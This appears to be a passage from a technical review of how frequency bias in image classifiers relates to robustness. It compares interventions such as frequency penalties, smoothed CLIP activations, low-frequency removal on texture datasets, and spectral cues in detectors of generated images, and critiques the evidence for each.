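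The penalty towards low frequencies changed which frequencies the model relied on, as well as which it was sensitive to. On CIFAR-10 images that contained only the lowest five rings of frequencies, a ResNet-50 with this penalty scored 78.3 per cent, while an ordinary one scored 18.6. On whole images, its accuracy was lower, at 87.1 per cent against 94.9. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty barely reduced accuracy on whole images. The table gives accuracy in per cent on this subset, with corruptions at severity 2 of 5.

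| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Zoom blur | Snow | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 59.2 | 69.8 | 46.8 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Towards low frequencies, λ = 0.5 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 70.6 | 52.1 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Towards low frequencies, λ = 1 | 83.8 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Towards high frequencies, λ = 0.5 | 87.3 | 60.4 | 70.6 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Towards high frequencies, λ = 1 | 86.9 | 56.3 | 63.9 | 48.1 | 41.8 | 38.1 |
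| Even sensitivity, λ = 0.5 | 88.5 | 65.8 | 73.9 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 53.0 |
| Even sensitivity, λ = 1 | 85.5 | 62.3 | 70.2 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 42.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8 | 38.8 | 57.6 | 47.4 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial | 81.8 | 58.4 | 66.3 | 50.3 | 13.7 | 18.5 |

The results for blur fit the frequency-based explanation. A strong penalty that biased the model towards low frequencies raised accuracy on defocus blur by 12 points, and an equally strong penalty towards high frequencies lowered it by 3.

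Low-frequency bias cannot be the whole reason why adversarial training does so badly on fog. The adversarially trained network and the one with the strong low-frequency penalty are both most sensitive to low frequencies, and their clean accuracies differ by only 2 points, but on fog the first scored 13.7 per cent and the second 46.7, slightly above ordinary training. One possible explanation is that the networks could differ greatly in how steeply they respond overall, which Pₖ would not show because it records only shares of the gradient. The strength of the penalty also sometimes mattered more than its target. Among networks trained for even sensitivity, doubling λ lowered accuracy on fog from 59.7 to 40.5 per cent, a larger difference than any between the three targets at the same strength. The main comparison leaves out noise, where the frequency-based explanation would predict the clearest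 benefit from a low-frequency bias.

These methods date from 2021 to 2023 and were designed mainly to raise scores on robustness benchmarks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have used interventions to test the frequency explanation, often in pretrained models.

### Smoother activations in CLIP

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, changed how smoothly CLIP's image encoder responds to its input. In the ResNet versions, they replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, which outputs the larger of x and zero. The replacement, BetaReLU, rounds off the corner at zero:

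f(x) = ½ x σ(βx / (1 − β)) + ½ (1 − β) log(1 + exp(x / (1 − β))),

where σ is the logistic function. As β approaches 1 this becomes ReLU, and smaller values give a smoother curve. In a ViT, they multiplied the learned weights of every LayerNorm by a factor γ. (LayerNorm is a step that standardises the values in each token and then rescales them.) A smaller γ should make the network's function simpler. They then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10.

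Both changes act directly on function frequency, and any effect on spatial frequency is indirect. To measure the indirect effect, Chang and colleagues split images into low, middle and high bands, with boundaries at 25 and 80 per cent of the maximum frequency. They took two images x₁ and x₂ from different classes and gradually replaced one band of the first with the same band of the second:

X(t) = x₁ + t (x₂ᵏ − x₁ᵏ), with t rising from 0 to 1.

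Here xᵏ is the part of an image in band k, and the other bands stay as they were. At each step they recorded the model's score for a class, z, before its conversion to a probability. Sensitivity to the band is the total change in the score, divided by the size of the change in the image:

Sᵏ = average of Σ |z(q+1) − z(q)| / ‖x₁ᵏ − x₂ᵏ‖.

The division is necessary because photographs differ far more in their low frequencies than in their high ones. The final measure is the ratio of low- to high-frequency sensitivity, and Chang and colleagues treat a higher ratio as a stronger simplicity bias (a preference for simple functions).

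The table shows the results for the fine-tuned ResNet-50. All columns after the ratio give accuracy in per cent. "Attack" is accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most increases the model's error. PGD could change each pixel by at most 3 per cent of the brightness range. Corruptions are at the third of five severity levels.

| β | Ratio | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Mean of 9 corruptions | Attack |
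|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 38.6 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 79.7 | 41.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 35.2 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 79.5 | 40.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4 | 91.4 | 38.8 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 81.3 | 28.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 26.2 | 94.4 | 91.4 | 78.6 | 26.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.42 | 96.6 | 91.2 | – | – | – | – | – |

The ratio increased almost entirely because high-frequency sensitivity fell, from 2.06 to 1.33 as β went from 1.0 to 0.6. Low-frequency sensitivity fell only from 3.28 to 3.22. The frequency account therefore predicts better accuracy on noise and little change on fog and contrast.

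The results were close to the opposite. From β = 1.0 to β = 0.7, accuracy fell by 12 points on shot noise but rose by more than 2 on contrast and about 1 on fog. The ResNet-101 version lost 8 points on shot noise and gained 3 on impulse noise. Chang and colleagues suggest that a strong simplicity bias helps less with corruptions because they cover a wide range of frequencies, but this does not explain why accuracy on shot noise fell so much.

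The ratio may be a poor guide to how models handle noise because it leaves out the middle band, which contains more of the power of pixel-wise noise than either of the other two bands. Its paths also replace one photograph's fine detail with another's, whereas noise adds a random pattern.

Accuracy on the newly collected photographs of CIFAR-10.1 rose from 90.2 to 92.3 per cent as β fell to 0.7. The usual trend would predict about half of this gain from the higher accuracy on CIFAR-10. Measured against the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, effective robustness rose from 0.6 points for the original network to 1.6 points at β = 0.7. With 2,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.6 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. At β = 0.6, where the ratio was highest, effective robustness was back to 0.6 points.

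In the ResNet-101, lowering β from 1.0 to 0.8 barely changed the ratio, from 0.57 to 0.58, but accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 rose by 1 point and accuracy under attack fell from 33.9 to 22.4 per cent. Chang and colleagues say numerical instability may explain an unusually large value of high-frequency sensitivity at this setting. If they are right, the true ratio may have risen by more; otherwise, smoothing affected robustness through something other than the ratio.

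They also tested on iWildCam, where the task is to recognise animals in camera-trap photographs and the shifted test images come from new locations. They conclude that this task needs a weaker simplicity bias than CIFAR-10, perhaps because its images contain more useful detail. The ViT results under shift give little support to that conclusion. The score, which is averaged over classes and balances missed animals against false alarms, was 24.7 with the original setting of γ = 1. It rose to 26.6 both when they lowered γ to 0.9 and when they raised it to 1.2, although these changes move the frequency ratio in opposite directions.

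Adversarial robustness mostly moved in the opposite direction to the ratio. Robustness fell in both ResNets as the activations became smoother. In the ViT, raising γ from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the ratio from 3.18 to 2.64 and raised accuracy under PGD from 21.7 to 32.5 per cent. Chang and colleagues argue that resisting attacks requires a more complex decision boundary. Smoother activations may also give the attacker more useful gradients, which would strengthen the attack and explain part of the apparent loss of robustness. Their transfer experiment is consistent with this. Perturbations computed on a smoother ResNet-50 fooled an unmodified ResNet-101 slightly more often, lowering its accuracy from 55.3 to 53.5 per cent.

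### Networks trained with brain data

The networks trained to match recordings of brain activity give the clearest case of a frequency profile without the robustness that usually comes with it. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared networks guided by activity from seven regions of the human visual system with an unguided baseline and three controls, including one guided by random signals.

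Across ten networks, the gain in robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of adversarial perturbation from 28 to 56 cycles, so the two rankings differed only by two swaps of neighbouring networks. But the choice of brain region determined most of the order in both rankings, and it could have affected robustness and the perturbation separately. More robust networks also had a larger share of perturbation below 3.5 cycles and a smaller share from 7 to 14 cycles (a correlation of −0.67), so the relationship was not a simple trade between low and high frequencies.

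Shao, Ren and colleagues steered networks towards one frequency band by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in some of the training images. This left the amplitudes unchanged, so the images kept their power spectra. The networks were 18-layer ResNets trained from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes, with five training runs for each condition.

Two further conditions tested a possible reason why earlier studies had found a benefit from blurred training images. A Gaussian blur fades out high frequencies gradually, so it leaves some of the middle band, from 28 to 56 cycles, which might have produced the benefit. The new conditions kept the phases that such blurs would preserve. If the middle band were responsible, these networks should have done better than the one steered only towards the lowest frequencies, and the network steered towards the middle band alone should have done best.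 But the middle-band network did worse than the baseline. Training on images that were actually filtered didn't improve robustness either, even with low-pass filters.

The size of the effects is also evidence against a frequency explanation. Steering towards low frequencies changed the frequency profile far more than brain guidance did, but the gain in robustness was modest at best. If low-frequency sensitivity were the main mechanism, steering should have improved robustness at least as much as brain guidance did.

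The researchers measured which pairs of 1,000 images each network represented as similar, and compared these similarities with recordings from three brain regions. Most steered networks matched the recordings no better than the baseline did. One network steered strongly towards low frequencies matched two of the regions slightly better, but still far less well than the guided networks did. These results suggest that steering may teach a network which frequencies to use but not which patterns to detect in them.

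The study separated the spectrum of a network's sensitivity from its resistance to adversarial attacks. It changed frequency bias only through the training images. Shao, Ren and colleagues point out that earlier research had improved adversarial robustness by placing a fixed low-pass layer at a network's input, though such a layer also changes the gradients that the attack uses.

### Low-pass filters in adversarially fine-tuned CLIP

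Low-pass filtering at the input can also develop through training. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined CLIP models fine-tuned on adversarial images in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*. They took the Fourier transform of the weights in the first layer, which turns image patches into tokens, and subtracted the corresponding amplitudes for ordinary CLIP. The fine-tuned layer responded more strongly to low frequencies and generally less strongly to high ones.

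To test how much this layer mattered, Nie and colleagues moved parts of FARE, one of the fine-tuned models, into ordinary CLIP one after another. They tested each combination on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary CLIP classified none of the attacked images correctly. Replacing only its first layer with FARE's raised accuracy to 55.0 per cent, and also replacing the attention module of the first block raised it to 80.7 per cent.

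The replacement shows that the first layer is responsible for much of the robustness, but it doesn't show that the layer's low-pass shape is the cause. The new layer differs from the old one in every weight, so its response to colour and the overall strength of its output may differ too. When Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a strong attack rose to 8.6 per cent at most. Their networks, data and attacks were different, but the small effect suggests that smoothing alone may not account for a gain of 55 points. A more specific test would be to give ordinary CLIP's own first-layer weights the same frequency response as FARE's.

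The second part of the gain seems to have little to do with frequency. In FARE, the first attention block produced nearly the same output whatever the image, so it could not pass on much of an adversarial perturbation at any frequency. Its outputs for 500 random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its output for a plain white image, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

Nie and colleagues used both findings in a method called R-Adapt. It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, blurs the input with a Gaussian filter, and adds a fixed signal to the first block to imitate the attention pattern of a robust model. Averaged over 16 classification datasets, its accuracy was higher than FARE's by 10.8 points on clean images and 4.4 points under attack. Because R-Adapt combines the two changes, this result does not show how much the filter contributed.

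The 0 per cent score for ordinary CLIP also casts some doubt on the adversarial results of Chang and colleagues. Their fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified 41 per cent of images correctly under an attack that allowed pixel changes almost twice as large. The models and datasets differed, but a gap this large suggests that their PGD attack may have been too weak to measure robustness reliably.

### Changes in bias compared with changes in robustness

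The table shows the measured change in frequency bias alongside the change in robustness. It separates natural shifts and corruptions from adversarial attacks, and a dash means the study reports no direct result.

| Intervention | Frequency bias | Natural shifts and corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMix | Less reliance on high frequencies | Lower mean corruption error | – |
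| Penalty towards low frequencies | Sensitivity moved to low frequencies | Large gains on blur, little change on fog | – |
| Smoother activations in CLIP's ResNet-50 | Less sensitivity to high frequencies | Small gain on CIFAR-10.1, large loss on shot noise at β = 0.7 | Less robust |
| Steering below 3.5 cycles | Sensitivity moved to low frequencies | – | Little or no gain |
| Steering to 28–56 cycles | Sensitivity moved to that band | – | Less robust |
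| First layer from adversarially fine-tuned CLIP | Low-pass first layer | – | Much more robust |

Frequency bias and robustness to corruptions changed together most clearly when the corruption removed or disturbed fine detail and the training directly discouraged the model from using that detail. RobustMix and the low-frequency penalty are examples, and the total-variation penalty of Saikia and colleagues probably is too. The main exception is smoothing CLIP's activations, which lowered the model's measured sensitivity to high frequencies but made shot noise more harmful. For newly collected photographs and other natural shifts, the gains were small and came mostly with higher clean accuracy.

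A stronger bias towards low frequencies came with lower adversarial robustness in the smoothed CLIP models, roughly unchanged robustness in the steered ResNets, and much higher robustness in CLIP with a fine-tuned first layer. Weak attacks might explain the result for the smoothed CLIP models. But the steered ResNets gained little robustness despite a large low-frequency bias, so the robustness of adversarially fine-tuned CLIP probably depends on more than the frequencies its first layer lets through.

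## Frequency shortcuts in texture images and in detectors of generated images

Most methods for changing a model's frequency bias push it towards low frequencies. This should help only if low frequencies predict the label more reliably than high ones, which is not the case for some kinds of image. A model can learn a frequency shortcut in any part of the spectrum. The shortcut is a narrow set of frequencies that the model uses to classify images because they predict the label in the training data, even though they don't predict it reliably in other data.

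### How a narrow band becomes a shortcut

The variance formula for a linear score assumed that a shift adds changes unrelated to the label. A shortcut fails for a different reason: a cue that accompanied the label in training stops doing so. For images of class y, the average change in the score is

Σ ŵ(k)\* E[δ̂(k) | y],

where E[δ̂(k) | y] is the average change at frequency k over the images of that class.

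Suppose a classifier gives positive scores to grass and negative scores to gravel. In the training photographs, most of the grass was in sunlight and most of the gravel in shade. For a typical photograph of grass, average brightness adds 3 to the score and texture adds 1. If new photographs show grass in shade and gravel in sunlight, the score for grass becomes −3 + 1 = −2, so the classifier labels it gravel even though the texture has not changed. The average power spectrum of the whole test set could still match that of the training set, since both contain as many bright pictures as dark ones.

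Networks can learn high-frequency cues before low-frequency ones. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, made four artificial datasets of 32-pixel images with four classes each. In each dataset, one class contained frequencies from a single band, and the other classes contained frequencies from three or all four bands. An 18-layer ResNet learned to recognise the single-band class first in every dataset, even when its band was the highest. The network therefore first learned whichever frequencies separated the classes most easily.

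One of the other classes contained frequencies from all four bands. Deleting two bands from the test images changed recognition of this class by only about a percentage point in two of the datasets. The networks had evidently learned to classify it from part of the spectrum, although the rest was available.

### Searching one frequency at a time

Wang and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They deleted one frequency from every image of a class, recorded how much the network's loss rose, and repeated this for each frequency. The 5 per cent of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most form the class's dominant frequency map.

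To test a map, they filtered all the test images to keep only the map's frequencies. The true positive rate is the share of the class's own images that the network still recognises. The false positive rate is the share of other images that it now assigns to the class. If both are high, the network assigns images with these frequencies to the class almost regardless of what they show, which suggests a shortcut. The table gives both rates in per cent for three classes, with the false positive rate second.

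| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80, 12 | 54, 19 | 80, 4 |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26, 1 | 18, 6 | 22, 1 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16, 1 | 88, 24 | 34, 3 |
| ResNet-18 with stylised images | 6, 0 | 6, 6 | 98, 55 |
| ResNet-50 | 16, 5 | 70, 23 | 42, 4 |
| VGG16 | 6, 5 | 70, 42 | 66, 4 |

Augmentation often replaced one shortcut with another. AugMix greatly weakened the shortcut for zebras but strengthened the one for container ships. Training with stylised images, which makes texture less useful, produced a strong shortcut for Siamese cats that seems to depend on shape. AutoAugment weakened all three shortcuts.

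Wang and colleagues also tested a vision transformer with the maps from the ResNet trained on stylised images. The transformer recognised 92 per cent of the filtered container ships and 82 per cent of the filtered Siamese cats. They conclude that shortcuts transfer between models. The cat result fits this conclusion, but the ResNet had recognised only 6 per cent of the filtered ships, so the transformer must have used those frequencies differently from the ResNet.

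To study generalisation, Wang and colleagues collected 700 cartoons, paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ten related classes, with horses replacing zebras, for example, and fishing vessels replacing container ships. No network in the table labelled more than 6 per cent of the horses as zebras, though average accuracy over the ten classes was 37 to 49 per cent. Five of the six networks did better than their average on fishing vessels, whose texture resembles that of container ships. Wang and colleagues argue that a shortcut harms generalisation when its texture is missing and gives a false impression of generalisation when the texture is present. The horses are weak evidence for this, because stripes are a real difference between zebras and horses, so a network that does not label a horse as a zebra has not obviously made a mistake.

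### Shortcuts across all of ImageNet

Deleting frequencies one at a time is slow and, like other filter tests, can miss frequencies that substitute for one another. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for sets of frequencies instead. They divided the spectrum into large blocks, kept a random 60 per cent of them, and measured each class's loss on the filtered images. They repeated this many times, kept the best sets for each class, and searched within those sets using smaller blocks. Six such stages leave 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent, of the spectrum.

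The older search method would take an estimated 8,500 hours on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, while the new one took 220. On ImageNet-10, the new search found sets of frequencies that let an 18-layer ResNet recognise at least 60 per cent of the filtered images in six classes, compared with two classes for the older search. For oxen, the share recognised rose from 2 to 90 per cent.

However, the new definition of a shortcut uses only the true positive rate. A class counts as a shortcut class if the network recognises more than a chosen share of its filtered images. This covers reliable textures as well as misleading ones, and could also include a class that the network predicts for most filtered images.

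The researchers compared shortcut classes with the other classes in two ResNets, a vision transformer and CCT, a small transformer that starts with convolutional layers. Shortcut classes had higher accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, and under a simple adversarial attack. The two groups had about the same accuracy on sketches, and shortcut classes did worse on the renditions in ImageNet-R.

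The result on ImageNet-R is the most useful because the order of the two groups reversed. The shortcut classes did better on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes that ImageNet-R covers but worse on renditions, so they cannot have done worse just because they were harder to recognise in general. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most of the shortcuts are textures, which mild corruption preserves and a painting replaces.

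Having more shortcuts did not make a network worse overall. CCT had the most shortcut classes of the four networks, and its accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same as a ResNet-50's (80.6 and 80.1 per cent). On ImageNet-C, CCT scored 57.7 per cent and the ResNet-50 scored 48.9. CCT may have learned other features alongside its shortcuts. For the class "window screen", by contrast, an 18-layer ResNet recognised 94 per cent of the filtered images but only 66 per cent of the complete ones, so the rest of the picture reduced its accuracy.

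### Removing low frequencies from texture images

Important shortcuts in object photographs are often textures, but when texture defines the class, a shortcut may instead be something smooth, such as the lighting. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, looked for smooth shortcuts in microscope images of colorectal tissue (14 classes) and photographs of fabrics (TextileNet, 27 classes) and ground surfaces (GTOS, 40 classes). They also studied TinyGenImages, a collection of real and computer-generated pictures, and used CIFAR-10 for comparison.

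They split images into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. For a row of N pixels, its coefficients are, up to a scale factor,

X(k) = Σ x(n) cos(π(2n + 1)k / 2N).

The number k counts half-cycles across the row. Unlike Fourier coefficients, these coefficients are real numbers, so they have no separate phase. For an image, the transform runs along both rows and columns and gives a table of coefficients X(u, v). The average brightness is in the top-left corner, and frequency rises towards the bottom right.

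Şirin and colleagues grouped the coefficients into diagonals, on which u + v is constant. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 447 diagonals, and the first 17 contain 153 of its 50,176 coefficients. They removed diagonals by setting their coefficients to zero in each colour channel and transforming the result back into an image.

In one experiment, they removed several diagonals from both the training and test images and trained a new network from scratch. To measure frequency reliance, they left the training images alone, removed a single diagonal from the test images, and recorded the loss of accuracy as that diagonal's contribution. They identify a low-frequency shortcut when these contributions are concentrated at low frequencies and removing those frequencies raises ID accuracy. This definition therefore includes cues that fail on new images from the same collection, even without distribution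 shift.

With a ResNet-50, removing low frequencies raised ID accuracy on all four texture-driven datasets, by up to 10 percentage points. (The paper gives this as "10%", but it also describes the gap between accuracies of 0.90 and 0.88 as 2%, so the figures are evidently percentage points.) Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.6 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.3. In networks trained on complete images, the lowest diagonal contributed 28 per cent on GTOS and 24 per cent on tissue, while on CIFAR-10 the lowest 22 diagonals contributed roughly equally. Removing high frequencies made little difference on most of the datasets.

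The next table gives ID accuracy in per cent after the removal of the lowest diagonals, averaged over six settings of the training parameters.

| Diagonals removed | GTOS, ResNet-50 (SGD optimiser) | GTOS, ResNet-50 (Adam optimiser) | GTOS, ViT-Small | Tissue, ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 57.5 | 78.5 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 60.7 | 82.1 |
| 2 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 60.2 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 82.1 |
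| 8 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 61.7 | 82.2 |

Most of the gain comes from removing the first diagonal, which contains only the average of each colour channel. This is the same as subtracting an image's average colour from every pixel, so the shortcut on these two datasets seems to be mainly overall brightness and colour, at a spatial frequency of zero. This fits Şirin and colleagues' description of low-frequency content as background, such as shading and camera effects. It also fits their finding that removing low frequencies from only the brightness channel or only the colour channels did not eliminate the shortcut.

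Random changes of brightness and colour during training might have a similar effect, so they would be a useful comparison. The ordinary networks may also have been a weak baseline. Şirin and colleagues checked that their accuracies were close to published ones, and report 77 per cent for GTOS. With their main training settings, the best filtered ResNet-50 reached 77 per cent, while the ordinary one reached 69 per cent.

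Şirin and colleagues repeated the experiment with MobileNet-V3, a convolutional network with 2.5 million parameters, and two vision transformers, ViT-Small and ViT-Tiny. Across four architectures and three datasets (tissue, fabrics and ground), removing low frequencies raised in-distribution accuracy in 10 of 12 cases. Both exceptions were transformers trained on fabrics. The fabric photographs show people wearing the garments, so they include backgrounds and body shapes as well as texture. Removing a single diagonal spread the contributions of a ResNet-50 towards higher frequencies, but those of ViT-Small stayed concentrated at low frequencies. Şirin and colleagues conclude that transformers have a stronger bias towards low frequencies, which agrees with the filter tests of Benz and colleagues.

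### Fog, blur and new scenes

Fog at the mildest severity lowered the texture classifiers' accuracy on complete images by up to 70 points. With low frequencies removed, accuracy under fog was up to 40 points higher. Şirin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the loss of the shortcut.

But fog is mostly a low-frequency change, and they removed the low frequencies after adding it, so the filter deleted part of the fog along with part of the image. In the linear model, deleting a band removes its terms |ŵ(k)|² S(k) from the variance, whether or not the band was a shortcut. The 40-point gain combines the effect of removing fog with any improvement in what the network had learned.

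Results on two other datasets suggest that deleting the disturbance matters. Removing low frequencies lowered ID accuracy by about 1 point on GalaxyMNIST (pictures of galaxies) and EuroSAT (satellite images), so there was no shortcut by Şirin and colleagues' definition. Average accuracy under fog, blur and elastic stretching still rose by up to 3 points on GalaxyMNIST and 7 on EuroSAT. They argue that heavy reliance on low frequencies made these networks vulnerable even though the frequencies were useful.

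They also tried removing the low frequencies, adding fog, and then removing the low frequencies again. On GTOS, this brought accuracy nearly back to its level on images without fog. But the procedure still ends by filtering out the fog's lowest frequencies, so it does not solve the problem. A fairer test would add only the part of the fog that survives the filter, so that the ordinary network and the one trained on filtered images face the same disturbance.

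Without any filtering, mild fog greatly reduced the accuracy of texture classifiers, which depended on a few low frequencies, but hardly affected the CIFAR-10 network, which relied more evenly on different frequencies. Gaussian blur, which removes high frequencies, barely affected the texture classifiers. These results match the frequency account, although the same severity setting may not produce equally strong fog in 32-pixel and 224-pixel images. The results with filtering are harder to interpret. After low frequencies were removed, accuracy under blur rose in some cases and fell in others, because the networks had come to depend on the detail that blur destroys.

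The NICO++ dataset gives stronger evidence, because nobody added a disturbance to its photographs. *NICO++* (2022) introduced the dataset to test whether classifiers work in unfamiliar settings. Şirin and colleagues used a version with 60 classes, such as rabbits and flowers, each photographed in six settings: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. They trained a ResNet-50 on four settings and tested it on one of the other two. In the first two splits they present, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 8 points in one and up to 4 in the other. It also helped in seven further splits, some with only one training setting.

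The problem with fog partly remains. The two main splits appear to test on water and on dim photographs. Dim light changes overall brightness, and filtering removes that change from the test images, just as it removes some of the fog. But most of the nine splits test on other settings, where darkness is unlikely to explain the gain. In those splits, the network had probably learned to associate classes with background colours.

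Even these gains may overstate what the method would achieve in practice, because they are the best results over different numbers of removed diagonals, and a user would have to choose that number without seeing the new setting. The gains also do not measure effective robustness, because filtering may have raised ID accuracy too, as it did on the texture datasets.

### Pretrained models on ground surfaces

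Large pretrained models depended less consistently on the lowest frequencies. Şirin and colleagues trained a linear classifier for GTOS on features from DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP, keeping those models' weights fixed. They removed low frequencies from the training and test images as before.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Contributions of the lowest diagonals (%) | Effect of removing low frequencies |
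|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 | 6, 5 | ID accuracy up to 1.5 points higher, OOD up to 4 |
| DINOv3 | 840 | 3, 2.6 | ID accuracy stable, then falling |
| CLIP | 151 | 14, 8, 15, 11 | ID accuracy falls sharply |

They conclude that DINOv2 has a weak shortcut, that DINOv3 avoids it, and that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. They credit DINOv3's size, but its training also differs from DINOv2's, so either or both could explain the difference. They suggest that CLIP's simple image augmentation and its training on captions, which describe objects in broad terms, may have strengthened its bias.

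Unlike the networks trained from scratch, the fixed part of CLIP had learned only from complete images, so unfamiliar input may explain some of its drop in accuracy. By the researchers' definition, CLIP relies strongly on low frequencies but has no low-frequency shortcut, because removing those frequencies lowered its accuracy. CLIP is robust to natural shifts, so relying on low frequencies does not by itself make a model fragile.

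Pretraining on tissue images did not guarantee an advantage either. On tissue, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch rose from 84 to 88 per cent when low frequencies were removed. Two models pretrained on tissue images, Hibou-L and CONCH, scored 90 and 82 per cent. Hibou-L kept its accuracy when the first low frequencies were removed, while CONCH, which was also trained on text, lost accuracy sharply, as CLIP had.

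### High frequencies in detectors of generated faces

A detector of generated images has to distinguish real photographs from the output of programs that may be newer than its training data. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Frequency Bias Matters* that such detectors fail because they rely on high frequencies. The researchers studied ProGAN and StyleGAN, two generative adversarial networks (GANs) trained to generate faces from CelebA. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The average spectrum of each GAN's images differed from that of real faces, mostly at high frequencies and in a way specific to that GAN.

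Liu and colleagues trained four convolutional networks to distinguish real faces from faces generated by ProGAN. With complete images, the networks were accurate on ProGAN faces but poor on StyleGAN faces. Removing more of the high frequencies from both training and test images lowered accuracy on ProGAN faces. In two of the networks, ResNet-18 and Xception, it also greatly improved detection of StyleGAN faces and of ProGAN faces that had been compressed or had noise added.

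As further support, Liu and colleagues report a second experiment, in which a small detector's performance on StyleGAN improved for about six passes through the training data and then declined. They explain this with the Frequency Principle, assuming the detector learned low image frequencies first and high ones later. But that principle concerns the frequency of the function a network learns, not of the image, and the artificial datasets of Wang and colleagues show that a classifier can learn high spatial frequencies first. The decline could also be overfitting to ProGAN.

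Next, they changed the fake images so that their spectra matched those of real ones. For each fake image, they found 50 similar real images and 50 similar fakes, fitted a power law to the spectrum of each group, and rescaled the image's high frequencies by the ratio of the two curves. A network trained to restore real faces then corrected the remaining differences. Across 12 detectors, 33 to 100 per cent of the altered fakes passed as real. This suggests that the detectors depended heavily on spectral differences, though the restoring network could also have changed other features.

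The same procedure improved detection when Liu and colleagues applied it before both training and testing. The table gives the percentage of fake faces that the detectors recognised among those made by the GAN they had not trained on.

| Detector and training | ProGAN to StyleGAN | StyleGAN to ProGAN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 12.3 | 31.4 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation such as blur and compression | 59.2 | 67.2 |
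| ResNet-18, matched spectra | 81.1 | 86.1 |
| Xception, ordinary | 32.2 | 40.8 |
| Xception, augmentation such as blur and compression | 54.1 | 73.1 |
| Xception, matched spectra | 81.3 | 82.7 |

These scores cover only fake images. A detector that labelled every face fake would score 100 per cent, so the gains could have come with more false alarms. Measuring accuracy on real faces in the same tests would show whether they did.

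### Opposite bands in the same task

Şirin and colleagues found the shortcut in the low frequencies on TinyGenImages, and removing those frequencies improved detection. In a larger test, removing them also made a ResNet-50 trained on images from Midjourney up to 25 points more accurate on images from Glide, a generator it had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues instead improved transfer by removing high frequencies.

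Differences between the generators may explain part of the disagreement. Midjourney and Glide are not GANs, and most of the images in TinyGenImages come from newer kinds of generator. *LoRC* (2026) notes that later studies found the frequency patterns typical of GANs to be much weaker in images from diffusion models. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) reports that frequency cues are becoming harder to exploit. If fine detail gives a weaker signal, a detector is more likely to rely on brightness and colour.

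High frequencies can still be a useful cue for detecting images from newer generators. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, found that some generators produce too much high-frequency energy and others too little. A detector that learned to look for an excess would therefore fail on images with a deficit. But they also found that the spectra of images from GANs, diffusion models and other types of generator turn upwards at the very highest frequencies, whereas those of real images keep falling.

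They trace the upturn to the nonlinear activation functions inside a generator. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency, since cos²(kt) = ½ + ½ cos(2kt), and repeated layers can move energy to even higher frequencies. When they removed the activations from the part of one generator that produces the pixels, the upturn almost vanished. So a detector can find both a generator-specific cue and a more general one in the high frequencies.

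Differences between the datasets are another likely cause. Liu and colleagues used centred, aligned faces, and their GANs were trained on the same collection that the real faces came from. Brightness, colour and layout were therefore probably similar in real and fake images, leaving few low-frequency differences for a detector to exploit. TinyGenImages combines varied ImageNet photographs with images from seven generators, and the generated images may differ from the photographs in their typical colours and lighting.

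The larger collection behind TinyGenImages is also flawed because its real and generated images differ in compression and size, and *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) shows that detectors can learn these differences. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) found less high-frequency content in real images than in a generator's reconstructions of them, and suggests that JPEG compression is the reason. Removing low frequencies could make a detector rely more on such compression traces. The traces separate real from generated images whatever the generator, so they could also help the detector transfer from Midjourney to Glide.

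This explanation is uncertain because retraining detectors on images with more uniform compression and size improved their accuracy across generators. The size differences may have harmed transfer even if the compression differences helped. Removing low frequencies again, this time from these more uniform images, would show how much of the 25-point gain remains.

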